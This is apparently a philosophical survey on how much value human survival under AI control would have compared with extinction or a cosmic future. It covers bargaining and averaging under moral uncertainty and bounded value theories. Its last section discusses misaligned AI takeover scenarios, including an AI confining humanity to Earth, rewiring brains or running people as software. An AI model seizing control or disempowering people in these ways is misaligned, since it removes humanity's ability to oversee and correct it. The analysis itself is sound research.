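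Extinction is a natural fallback for someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone. Someone with the same ethical beliefs who expects the AI to leave people alone would get a share of 0.8 instead of 9 × 10⁻¹². Averaging keeps this kind of empirical forecast out of the value of an outcome, and on this point it seems clearly better than bargaining.

### One decision or all of them

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have two main complaints about their own method. The first concerns a donor, James, who is unsure whether human poverty or animal suffering matters more and wants to split his money between them. Averaging usually favours giving everything to one cause, while the Nash method can favour splitting. But if the value on each theory is proportional to the money spent, the Nash method ranks splitting no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving the whole sum to the winning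 cause. Few people who want to split their donations would accept the coin toss, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that the method recommends splitting for the wrong reason.

The second is the *problem of small worlds*. As the example of Jenny showed, the method can give different advice depending on whether a person settles two choices separately or together. Decision theorists generally accept that the fundamental description of a person's choice covers her whole life, but nobody can reason with a description that large. A practical method therefore has to give roughly the same advice when it is applied to smaller descriptions. This method does not, whereas averaging does if the theories treat the issues as separable.

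Because of these two complaints, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in the 2019 working paper that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, the kind that rescales theories by a structural feature such as their variance. They thought the strongest argument for bargaining was its greater resistance to fanaticism. In the version published in 2024, they leave open whether bargaining or averaging is better.

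In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) reply to the problem of small worlds by proposing that a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Nobody can plan her whole life at once, but Jenny can easily make two choices together, so she should follow the resulting compromise. The three authors add that variance normalisation has its own small-worlds problem, which Lloyd describes in an unpublished manuscript.

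Their rule is sensible for Jenny, but it makes the reservation's value harder to determine. A foundation that can plan five years of grants has more to trade than one that can plan only one, so two foundations with identical beliefs about ethics could value human survival on a reservation differently because one has better planners.

### Giving each theory its own money

Three philosophers, working separately at first and then together, developed a form of bargaining that begins by giving each theory its own resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, asks the reader to imagine dividing herself into sub-agents, each fully committed to one theory, and giving each a share of her money and time proportional to her credence in its theory. Someone with 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in a person-affecting view might then spend 60% of her donations on reducing existential risk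 and 40% on global poverty. Averaging would send everything to existential risk, even at 1% credence in total utilitarianism.

Plant also considers a person with 10% credence in Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give away a large proportion of what they have. Averaging favors following that view because its stakes are high. Under Plant's approach, the sub-agent for Singer's view gives away all of its 10% of her resources, the others give a little of theirs, and she donates slightly more than a tenth in total.

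In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives each theory's representative a share of the resources equal to the credence in that theory. She may spend it as she likes, swap it, or sign contracts. This fixes the disagreement point, because if the representatives cannot agree, each spends what she owns. Lloyd avoids Nash's formula because it applies only to theories that rank gambles by expected value, and some theories are more cautious than that. He instead considers the deals that no representative would refuse and that no other deal improves on for everyone, and picks the one that leaves the worst-placed representative as high as possible in her own ranking.

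Trade between theories matters when spending separately would be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment so that more people are born, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception so that fewer are. If each theory's representative spent half the money, the effects would cancel out. Both consider malaria nets a decent second choice, so they sign a contract to fund only nets.

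These contracts can solve the problem that a small minority faces in a moral parliament. Suppose a donor with 1% credence in the linear theory has 100 units this year and 100 next year to split between the mercy and control projects from the parliament example. A unit spent on mercy changes extinction risk by a fixed sliver. A unit spent on control changes it by 0.7 slivers this year but only 0.1 next year. The linear theory's representative has one unit each year. If she doesn't trade, she spends both on control and changes the risk by 0.8 slivers in total.

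The linear representative could instead offer to spend next year's unit on mercy, which would gain the bounded representative 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 slivers. In return, the bounded representative would spend some of this year's money on control, losing 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 slivers per unit. Both benefit if that amount is between one seventh of a unit and seven units, and Nash's formula and Lloyd's rule both set it at about 3.6. The donor then spends about 4.6 units on control this year and none next year. The linear representative gets 3.2 slivers, four times as much as before, whereas a single linear delegate with the same credence got nothing in the parliament.

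### Jackson cases, and the claim to dissolve fanaticism

Dividing resources by credence gives terrible advice in *Jackson cases*, named after the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which the sensible choice is one the person knows is not the best. In the standard example, 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Blocking the correct shaft saves them all, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills ten. Blocking either shaft would be reckless, although one of those two choices is certain to be the best.

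Kaczmarek and colleagues construct a version with moral uncertainty. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. The person is evenly split between a theory on which all the animals count equally and one on which a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe:

| Option | Animals count equally | A canary counts for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 |
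| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each representative owned half the bricks and used them on her favourite shaft, every animal would die. The reply is that, in a choice between separate options, each representative instead owns a lottery ticket, with a chance of making the decision equal to the credence in her theory. Before the draw, she may sign contracts about what she will do if she wins. With no contract, the expected value is (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 15 on the first theory and (10 + 5) ÷ 2 = 7.5 on the second. If both promise to block neither shaft, the values are 16 and 8, so they sign, and the person leaves both shafts open, as most people would advise.

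This reply works because a good compromise is on the list. When there is none, the lottery still settles the choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a person with 10% credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so there is a one in ten chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three also offer a version in which she does whatever the lottery was most likely to select.

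Like the trolley case, the urn comparison has two options and no room for a compromise between them. The first version of their method therefore results in a lottery between the reservation and the gamble, and the second gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory.

Their claim about fanaticism rests on two features of the method. A representative can spend only what she owns, and multiplying every value her theory assigns by ten changes neither her budget nor the contracts she signs. Plant gives the example of a charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. A person with almost no credence in the religion would give the charity almost none of her money, even though, according to that religion, the stakes are incomparably larger than the value of a life.

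Those who favour averaging will reply that this discards information, an objection Lloyd raises himself. If a person moves her credence from a theory to a version of it on which everything matters a hundred times more, his method gives the same advice. He answers that there are no such versions, because comparisons of size make sense only within a theory. His best example takes the two populations that Greaves and Ord used to show how units can reverse a verdict, and scales them up to the world. If a unit of total happiness were equal to a unit of average happiness, growing from 6 billion people to 24 billion while halving average happiness would have to matter 12 billion times more on the total view than on the average view. Any other fixed rate gives an equally strange result in some other case.

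His denial is less convincing for the linear and bounded theories, since both can count the same happy lives and give the first few nearly the same value. Lloyd discusses two similar kinds of utilitarianism, which differ only over whether animals count. He argues that human welfare might matter less on the theory that includes animals, because it is not all that matters there. By the same reasoning, a life on Earth might matter less on the linear theory because there could be so many others. This reading is possible, but it implies that a doctor who came to believe that value has no ceiling would have less reason to save her patients.

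Lloyd has a stronger argument against treating moral uncertainty like any other risk. Part of the case for maximising expected value is that good and bad luck even out over many independent gambles. Moral uncertainty does not even out, because if the linear theory is false, it is false in every decision a person makes. Greaves and Ord compared the pull of the total view to buying home insurance, but insurers stay solvent because houses burn down independently of one another.

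### Splitting the universe

If humanity keeps control of the future, the resources to divide are far larger than a donor's budget. Both theories in the running example rank the same future highest, so they would not conflict over how to use the universe. A conflict arises if theories disagree about the best use of matter. Suppose that on the linear theory the best use of every star and planet, including Earth, is to produce as much happiness as possible in whatever minds do so most efficiently, while the bounded theory values only human civilisations. Suppose too that neither theory values the other's use of a star.

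If the fallback is a lottery, weighted by credence, for control of everything, then with even credences each player expects half of her theory's maximum. On the tanh curve, a world with half the reservation's wellbeing is already worth 0.5, so the bounded player would rather have that world for certain than a 50% chance of controlling the universe. The Nash solution gives her about 24 star systems, each as well off as the reservation, and gives the linear player the rest of the 10²². Credence hardly affects this result, because the bounded player wants so little and the linear player loses so little by giving it up. Even 99% credence in the bounded theory only raises the bounded player's share to about 28 systems.

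Lloyd objects to lotteries as a fallback because they penalise caution. In one of his examples, a cautious theory with 60% credence ends up with half the money, because its representative gives up some of her share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. If the fallback is ownership instead, the bounded representative already has half the star systems at even credences. These are worth almost exactly 1 to her, so the linear representative can offer her almost nothing of value in return for them. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that when a representative is indifferent to a contract, the person may act on it or not. The linear theory may therefore end up with half the universe or nearly all of it.

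Writers on the long-term future proposed a similar division of resources without using formulas. In 2014 Bostrom proposed using AI to turn almost all of the accessible universe into matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while preserving the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, setting one aside would reduce the value achievable under a theory that values resources linearly by one part in 20 billion.

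In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask what humanity should wish for if a genie offered to rearrange the reachable universe in any way that physics allows. They propose preserving Earth and its surroundings and optimising everything else. They consider this a strong compromise because neither side gives up much. It might also prevent a war between groups that disagree about what the technology is for. Another variant divides the rest of the universe into parts, each guided by a different set of values.

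Baum and Owe admit that someone who wants as much value as possible has no reason to stop at Earth's edge, and that they cannot definitively refute her. Bargaining gives her a reason, which is that the other theory would otherwise have a claim on the whole universe. With even credences, the options look like this:

| Outcome | Linear theory | Bounded theory |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery for control of everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
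| Earth preserved, the rest optimised | almost 1 | 0.8 |
| Reservation | almost 0 | 0.8 |

Both players prefer the deal in the second row to the lottery. The linear player accepts it because she gets the stars in exchange for giving up Earth. In the reservation, Earth is exactly as good as in the deal, but an AI has taken the stars. The bounded player still receives everything the deal promised her, while the linear player does worse than she would have in the lottery. A person who finds the compromise attractive may overlook this loss and feel that the reservation is at least half of a fair settlement, because Earth is equally good in both.

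Lloyd's view of old contracts supports this conclusion. He argues that the "dead hand" of past evidence should not bind a person, so she should follow the contracts her representatives would have signed had they always known what she knows now. If she learns that humanity can no longer reach the stars, she should conclude that the linear representative would never have traded a claim to Earth for them.

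Even the original deal needs adjusting when credence in the bounded theory is high. At 99% credence, the bounded player expects 0.99 from the lottery, so she would reject an Earth worth 0.8 and hold out for at least three star systems. A galaxy would easily satisfy her, but the reservation gives her one planet, and nobody is left who could ask for more.

The preserve also has value as insurance. Baum and Owe point out that attempts to optimise the universe might fail, for example because an AI told to maximise happiness fills space with smiley faces, and that Earth would then keep its value. Humanity's situation would be very close to a reservation. Baum and Owe add that the boundary around Earth might also fail.

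A bargain made in advance could therefore include a clause protecting Earth even if humanity loses control of everything else. The linear player would lose almost nothing by agreeing, because Earth is only about 10⁻²² of what she cares about. But if adding the clause reduced humanity's chance of keeping control by even one in a million, her expected loss would be 10¹⁶ times what Earth is worth on her theory, and the bounded player would have to give her something else in return.

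## 2020 to 2026: whether bounded theories are satisfied with Earth

Every method that gave the reservation a large share of value did so because the bounded theory assigned it 0.8. That number was only an illustration, and Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few plausible bounded theories make so much of the possible value so easy to reach. If they are right, a person could be certain that value has a ceiling and still think that a humanity confined to Earth has lost nearly all the value it could have had.

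### Everyone else in the universe

In the bounded theory's formula, V = f(W), W is everyone's wellbeing. The running example sets W to zero if humanity dies out, but "everyone" also includes past humans, animals that can suffer or enjoy their lives, and any aliens. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) calls those whose lives stay the same whatever one chooses the *background population*. Its main result, first circulated in a 2020 preprint, is that a large enough background population makes many theories that differ greatly from the total view behave as if value added up.

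The average view shows how this works. Suppose the background Z has |Z| members with average wellbeing c, and one adds a group X. The world's average then changes by

(total wellbeing of X − c × |X|) ÷ (|X| + |Z|).

If Z is far larger than any group one could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so only the numerator affects the ranking. The numerator is a critical-level theory with critical level c, and it grows in proportion to the number of people added. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for Hurka's variable value theories and show that several egalitarian theories come to agree with prioritarianism.

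They estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the past 500 million years. Someone who thinks a mouse should count for less than a person can weight animals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, which reduces the mammal total to about 10¹³. The universe is at least 154 times larger than the part humans could ever reach, so if life is common, more than 99% of it is out of reach.

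Tarsney and Thomas do not discuss confinement by an AI, but their formula applies to it directly. Suppose the reservation holds 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, the best future holds 10²² times as many, all of them are equally good, and the background has an average wellbeing of zero. On the average view, the reservation's share of value is then:

| Background population | Size | Reservation's share |
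|---|---|---|
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 10¹³ | 0.9999 |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.13 |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.0002 |
| Aliens, a hundred times as many as in the best future | 10⁴¹ | 10⁻²² |

Under the same theory, the reservation can be nearly perfect or nearly worthless, depending on how one counts mice and whether aliens exist. The average wellbeing of the background population matters too. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that wild animals may well have lives that are bad on balance, in which case the average view could favour human survival even if most future human lives were slightly bad. If the background population is mostly aliens who are happier than the people on the reservation, those people lower the average, and on this view the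 reservation is worse than extinction.

The running example's theory is about total wellbeing, which Tarsney and Thomas's theorems do not cover. Forethought's paper, which MacAskill wrote with Guive Assadi, makes a similar argument for it, as do Moorhouse and MacAskill. Let N be the wellbeing of the background, x the wellbeing on the reservation, and X the wellbeing in the best future, which is 10²² times x. A smooth curve is almost straight over short distances, so

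f(N + x) − f(N) ≈ x × f′(N),

where f′(N) is the slope of the curve at N. If the slope is also nearly constant all the way from N to N + X, the best future adds X × f′(N). The slopes cancel, and the reservation's share is x ÷ X = 10⁻²², exactly as on the linear theory.

This only works if the curve bends gently when N is large, and the tanh curve does not. Near its ceiling, each additional star system closes about 89% of whatever gap remains, no matter how many systems there already are. A curve that approaches its ceiling more slowly, such as f(W) = W ÷ (W + ¼), does behave as the argument requires. Both curves give the reservation 0.8 when there is no background:

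| Background, measured in reservations | Share on tanh | Share on W ÷ (W + ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 1 million | 0.89 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10²⁴ | 0.89 | 10⁻²² |

It would be odd to give the tanh column much weight, because with a background of 10²⁴, the most humanity could add on that curve is roughly 1 divided by a number with 10²⁴ digits. The reservation keeps 89% of that amount, but the amount is too small to matter. Someone who thinks human survival is important cannot both hold this theory and believe in a large alien population.

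A theory can avoid these results by counting only beings in the region that one's choices could affect, which excludes past animals and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. It also brings people who share a theory into conflict. In their example, two people want to maximise average wellbeing, each counting only those who will live in her own future. The earlier person creates someone with a wellbeing of −1 instead of 0 because this will lead the later person to create three happy people instead of one. Both would have preferred the three happy people without the unhappy one.

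Tarsney and Thomas found one theory that never comes to agree with a simple sum. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each a weight that is smaller than the previous one by a fixed proportion. When the background population is large, however, adding people makes the world worse unless they are at least as well off as its best-off members. Tarsney and Thomas consider this absurd. The theory would not help the case for the reservation either, since the people there would have to be at least as happy as the happiest alien.

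### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

A defender of the 0.8 can say that the ceiling applies only to the value humanity adds. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a theory on which humanity is like a bubble rising from the ocean floor, and only the contents of our own bubble matter, however many others there are. Value elsewhere then no longer affects the calculation, and the reservation's share returns to 0.8.

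The main objection is that such theories violate *stochastic dominance*. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to produce a world of any given quality or better, and more likely for some level of quality. Suppose a coin toss settles whether an alien civilisation has no wellbeing or has as much as one reservation. Humanity chooses between two plans, which add these amounts:

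| | Aliens have 0 | Aliens have 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A adds | 1 | 1 |
| Plan B adds | 2 | 0.1 |
| World total under plan A | 1 | 2 |
| World total under plan B | 2 | 1.1 |

Plan A gives the world a value of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and plan B gives it 1.1 or 2 with equal probability, so plan B is better for the world. But if a tanh function bounds the value of humanity's contribution, plan A is worth 0.80 and plan B only 0.54, because humanity might add almost nothing under plan B.

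*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) traces violations like this one to the combination of caring about the difference one makes and being averse to risk. A ceiling on value creates that combination because the value curve flattens. The paper also shows that agents of this kind can jointly defeat their own purposes. If a thousand civilisations each choose between a guaranteed reservation and a 60% chance of ten star systems, with extinction otherwise, each one takes the reservation, because it values that at 0.8 and the gamble at 0.6. If they had all gambled, about 400 would have died out, but the universe would almost certainly hold about six times as much wellbeing.

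The forum post *Better difference-making views* proposes a repair: sort the possible outcomes of each option from worst to best and compare them in that order, ignoring which outcome goes with which state of the world. If humanity does nothing, the sorted totals are 0 and 1. Plan A's totals of 1 and 2 exceed these by 1 and 1, and plan B's totals of 1.1 and 2 exceed them by 1.1 and 1. Plan B now scores slightly higher than plan A, at 0.82 against 0.80, and a guaranteed reservation still scores 0.8 when the background is known. This gives someone attracted to difference-making a way around the dominance problem, but she still has to explain why it matters who creates the wellbeing.

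She also has to set the ceiling correctly. If the curve bends at ten times the scale assumed in the running example, the reservation's share is 0.11, and at a thousand times it is 0.001. If reaching 0.8 takes a galaxy of people as well off as those on the reservation, the reservation gets only about 2 × 10⁻¹².

Forethought points out that the ceiling cannot be too low either. If humanity were already close to it, the future would hold little additional value, and there would be little reason to worry about extinction for the sake of later generations. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far. Bostrom's estimate leaves room for 10¹⁶ more on Earth, and the best future would hold 10²² times as many, or 10³⁸. The reservation does well only if a total between 10¹¹ and 10¹⁶ lives is enough to come close to the ceiling. That range covers five of the twenty-seven orders of magnitude between humanity's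 past and the best future, so spreading credence evenly over all twenty-seven gives the ceiling a less than one in five chance of falling there. An even spread is arbitrary, and common-sense judgments about gambles do favour the low end, but the idea of a ceiling does not itself imply one near the number of lives Earth could hold.

### Suffering, and ceilings without floors

So far, W has been a single sum in which suffering cancels happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways to put a ceiling on value when a world contains both. Let G be the total of good things and B the total of bad things, each measured in reservations. *Joint aggregation* applies the curve to the difference, so V = f(G − B). *Separate aggregation* applies the curve to each total and then takes the difference, so V = f(G) − f(B).

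Suppose humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad. With the tanh curve, both options are worth almost exactly 1 on joint aggregation, with the 10 units very slightly ahead. On separate aggregation, the first is worth 0.2 and the second is still worth almost 1. The two methods differ far more about civilisations that fill the universe:

| Future | Good | Bad | Joint | Separate |
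|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation with a little suffering | 1 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Cosmic civilisation without suffering | 10²² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One part in 10²³ bad | 10²² | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| One part in 10²² bad | 10²² | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| One part in 10²¹ bad | 10²² | 10 | 1 | almost 0 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation the more natural method, and they conclude that it makes a near-best future very hard to achieve, since a civilisation would have to eliminate practically all suffering. The same method counts in the reservation's favour, because one planet can hold only a limited amount of suffering. On this theory, the reservation is better than any cosmic civilisation in which more than about two parts in 10²³ go badly. If no civilisation could keep suffering that rare, the best use of the universe would be to settle a few dozen star systems and leave the rest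 empty.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that whatever the AI does with the other stars has no value, good or bad. If one part in 10²² of its activity involved suffering as bad as life on the reservation is good, separate aggregation would give the whole outcome a value of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, no better than extinction.

Joint aggregation has a different problem, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call *scale tipping*. On this view, if a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out a million galaxies of suffering, the future is worth as much as extinction. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, adding one such utopia around a single star makes that future nearly ideal. It is hard to believe that so small a change could matter so much. The reservation's high share on joint aggregation depends on the same feature, because a single inhabited system raises the universe's value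 from 0 to 0.8.

Both methods also have to settle whether badness has a limit. Forethought describes an *infernotopia*, in which all the resources of the solar system support beings who live very long lives in agony. Someone could try to prevent it with a technology that might painlessly end everything beforehand but would otherwise make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If badness has a floor and the first hell is already 99% of the way to it, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Using the technology at those odds seems far too reckless, which suggests that badness has no floor even if goodness has a ceiling.

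A ceiling without a floor makes large futures dangerous. The best possible use of the 10²² reachable star systems is worth only 1, but using them all to create suffering would be worth about −10²². Suppose free humanity has a probability q of ending up there and otherwise achieves the best future. The expected value is

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 10²².

This falls below 0.8 when q exceeds about 2 × 10⁻²³, and below zero when q exceeds about 10⁻²². Nobody could be confident that q is so small. On this theory, a guaranteed reservation and painless extinction are both better bets than letting humanity settle the stars.

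The reservation's share of value stays at 0.8 throughout because the gamble that defines it includes only the best future and extinction. The share therefore understates how much such a theory favours a small and safe world over an open future. This advantage vanishes if the AI itself might create large-scale suffering, since a one in 10²² chance of that would count just as heavily against its takeover. Moorhouse and MacAskill count the tendency to favour extinction against theories with a ceiling and no floor. That tendency should worry anyone who wants to keep the reservation at 0.8, because one of the more plausible ways to reject a floor also makes it better, in practice, for humanity to die out than to be free.

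### Whether the reservation is a utopia

Even a theory with its ceiling in the right place might value the reservation less than common-sense utopia. People in that utopia are free to leave Earth, settle their conflicts by bargaining, and keep advancing their scientific understanding. On the reservation, an AI has the final say on anything that might threaten its control, which could include much of science. The reservation may also have fewer people. If common-sense utopia's hundred billion people are worth 0.8 and the AI allows only ten billion, total wellbeing is a tenth as large and the tanh curve gives 0.11.

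Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent world. They treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each between 0 and 1. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile also scores about 0.03, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. They compare this to a person who has good relationships, money and physical health but is severely depressed, whose life can be much closer to an ordinary one than to the best.

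To apply this to the reservation, suppose that common-sense utopia's 0.8 is the product of five equal factors, each about 0.956, and that one of them is self-government. Lowering only that factor gives:

| Self-government factor | Value if the factors multiply |
|---|---|
| 0.956 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 |

If the five factors were instead added together, each contributing 0.16, losing self-government entirely would leave a total of 0.64. So the reservation's value depends both on how bad it is to live under an AI's control and on whether other goods can make up for that.

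In a milder case from Forethought's paper, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce diversity. The paper stipulates that these changes would lower the future's value by 5%, which would bring the reservation's value down only from 0.80 to 0.76. But that government would consist of people, and the civilisation it ruled could still settle space.

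How bad it is to lose self-government also depends on what makes a life go well. Moorhouse and MacAskill list three accounts. On hedonism, only experiences matter, so confinement is bad only to the extent that people feel it, and a generation born on the reservation might hardly think about it. On preference theories, how bad confinement is depends on what people want, and an AI that shaped their upbringing could make sure they never wanted to leave. Many readers will think this makes the situation worse. On objective-list theories, goods such as autonomy and achievement count whether or not anyone misses them, so the loss is real even if everyone is content.

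The loss is arguably small. Almost nobody alive today will ever leave Earth or noticeably influence how the world is run, and few people think this makes their lives only a tenth as good as they could be. People on the reservation could still raise families, write music and run their own towns. But humanity today can still change course, whereas people on the reservation could never correct the AI's decisions. A self-government factor between 0.5 and 0.9 seems easier to defend than one near zero, which would make a comfortable life under the AI worth about as much as never having lived. That range gives the reservation a value between about 0.4 and 0.75.

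A large civilisation can make up for such flaws through its size, but the reservation cannot. If poor government cuts the wellbeing each star system produces by 90%, the value of a civilisation with a thousand systems stays close to the ceiling, but the value of a single system falls from 0.8 to 0.11.

### Counting only people who already exist

Some theories that give no weight to galaxies or future generations seem to favor the reservation. Presentism counts only people alive at the time of the choice, so the number of planets makes no difference in itself. Extinction would cut short the lives of everyone now living, the reservation would let them live out their lives in comfort, and the best future would let them live somewhat better. If the best future adds a tenth to the quality of their remaining years and nothing to their length, the reservation's share of value is 1 ÷ 1.1, or about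 0.91.

Longer lives could change this completely. If the eight billion people living today divided the reachable universe, each would own more than a trillion star systems. If a person's wellbeing grew in proportion to her resources, as Bostrom thought possible for minds running on computers, the share would again be 10⁻²². So someone who counts only present people still has to decide whether there is a limit to how good a single life can be.

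Forethought reports from informal polls that most people would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This suggests that they value an ordinary remaining life more than half as much as the best one. Forethought warns that people may refuse simply because they do not want to die. That would not undermine the presentist's figure, though, if this desire is part of what makes survival good for them.

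Not everyone who rejects the total view ignores future people altogether. Many find it intuitive that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, while creating a happy one makes it neither better nor worse. Philosophers call this the *procreation asymmetry*. Mogensen discusses an argument of John Broome's which shows that the neutrality in this view is "greedy", because it can cancel other goods and bads. In one of his examples there are two possible people and three possible worlds:

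| World | Afryea's wellbeing | Beom-seok's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | never exists |
| 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |

World 3 is better than world 2, since it has the same people, more total wellbeing and perfect equality. But world 3 only adds a happy person to world 1, so it is not better than world 1. So world 2 cannot be better than world 1 either, even though it makes Afryea better off and gives Beom-seok a life worth living.

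The same reasoning applies to the reservation. Suppose that everyone now alive would have a lifetime wellbeing of 5 if humanity went extinct today and 6 on the reservation, where 10¹⁶ future people would also have 6. In a variant, present people get only 5 and the future people get 6.1. The variant seems better than the reservation, because it contains the same people and the gains to 10¹⁶ of them far exceed the losses to eight billion. But the variant is not better than extinction, because it only adds happy people. If so, the reservation is not better than extinction either, even though it lets everyone now alive live out their lives. It is not worse than extinction, since it makes no one worse off and every added life is good.

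The same is true of the best future, because it also benefits present people while adding happy lives. A person who accepts greedy neutrality therefore has no preference between the guaranteed reservation and any of the urns, whether the urn contains one white ball or ninety-nine. Her view assigns the reservation no share of value, and her delegate in a moral parliament would have to abstain.

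## 2022 to 2026: how writers on AI takeover have valued human survival under AI control

Writers on AI takeover often judge how valuable human survival under an AI would be, usually in passing and without naming a theory of value. Some think it would be worth almost nothing and others almost everything, and each judgment makes sense only under certain theories.

Ryan Greenblatt places a low value on human survival under AI control in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. He thinks that people with typical worldviews probably shouldn't act very differently if they put the chance that a misaligned takeover kills everyone at 90% rather than 10%. Survivors would still have lost power, and the future would probably be much less good because of what happened to the rest of the universe. He doesn't defend this valuation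 or name the theory behind it.

The running example can supply one. Suppose that humanity gets the best future if it prevents the takeover. Preventing it is then worth 1 minus the expected value of a takeover, which is the chance that people survive multiplied by the reservation's share of value:

| Reservation's share of value | Value of prevention if a takeover is 90% likely to kill everyone | Value if it is 10% likely | Fall |
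|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²² | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 70% |

If the share is below about 0.12, it changes the value of preventing a takeover by less than a tenth. Greenblatt's advice therefore suits anyone who is sure of the linear theory. It also suits someone who is 99% sure that value has a ceiling, provided she sets the value of Earth equal on both theories before averaging them. If she instead sets the value of the best future equal on both, her share is 0.79 and the advice looks wrong. Even then, she might not change what she does, because preventing a takeover could still be several times better than her next-best project.

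His "typical worldviews" must also exclude those that count only people now alive, because he says the same about expecting a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%, a difference of more than five billion lives.

### What counts as surviving

People could also survive a takeover without a reservation. Greenblatt points out that an AI could boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He counts software copies as survivors if the people consented or would have consented on reflection. But he counts people as dead if the AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, or changes them in some other way that they would consider as bad as dying. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with a planet of contented, rewired people, so Greenblatt's definition of survival depends on an assumption about what makes a life worth having.

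He also estimates what share of the resources it could eventually reach the AI would give up by sparing humans. Keeping physical humans alive would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month, and that delay would lose it well under a billionth of those resources. Preserving Earth would use more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as software might use about a trillionth.

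These figures measure what the AI gives up by waiting, and people on Earth receive far less. A billionth of the 20 billion reachable galaxies is 20 galaxies. An AI willing to give up that much to preserve Earth could instead run everyone as software and give them nearly 20 galaxies, at almost the same loss to itself. On the linear theory, that would be roughly ten trillion times as good as the reservation. On the bounded theory, it would be worth almost 1 instead of 0.8, as long as the software copies are conscious and are the same people.

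A reader's comment on the notes for Redwood Research describes preferences that would lead an AI to create a reservation. The AI loses 1 unit of value for each living person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. It would lose far more by killing eight billion people than it would gain by using the solar system, so it leaves them the solar system and keeps every other star.

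The same reader considers whether aliens might pay the AI to keep humans alive. The aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. If so, the linear theory plays no part in creating the reservation, because an AI or alien that cared only about total happiness would have no special reason to spare these eight billion people beyond the tiny amount of happiness one planet can hold.

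### Conserved like giant pandas

Survival also has almost no value in Forethought's comparison with giant pandas, but only because the example assumes a future of near-zero value. It doesn't establish that a future with comfortable humans would be worth so little.

The comparison also leaves open how many people survive. Conserving a species takes only enough members to breed. If the reservation in the running example holds ten billion people, a well-kept population of ten thousand has a millionth of the wellbeing, and its value on the bounded theory is about 0.000001 instead of 0.8. A panda in a good reserve may also be living about as well as a panda can, so the species has no larger future to lose. On the linear theory, humanity's loss of a larger future is almost the whole objection to the reservation. Someone who objects mainly to being kept, fed and managed by another species is appealing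 to the value of self-government, which makes the outcome bad at any scale.

Classing the reservation as a catastrophe affects how Forethought measures the value of an action. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it, with P′ and K′ for the same quantities after the action. The gain in expected value is then

(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

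Forethought calls the first term the action's existential impact and the second its trajectory impact. The formula leaves out differences in value between catastrophes.

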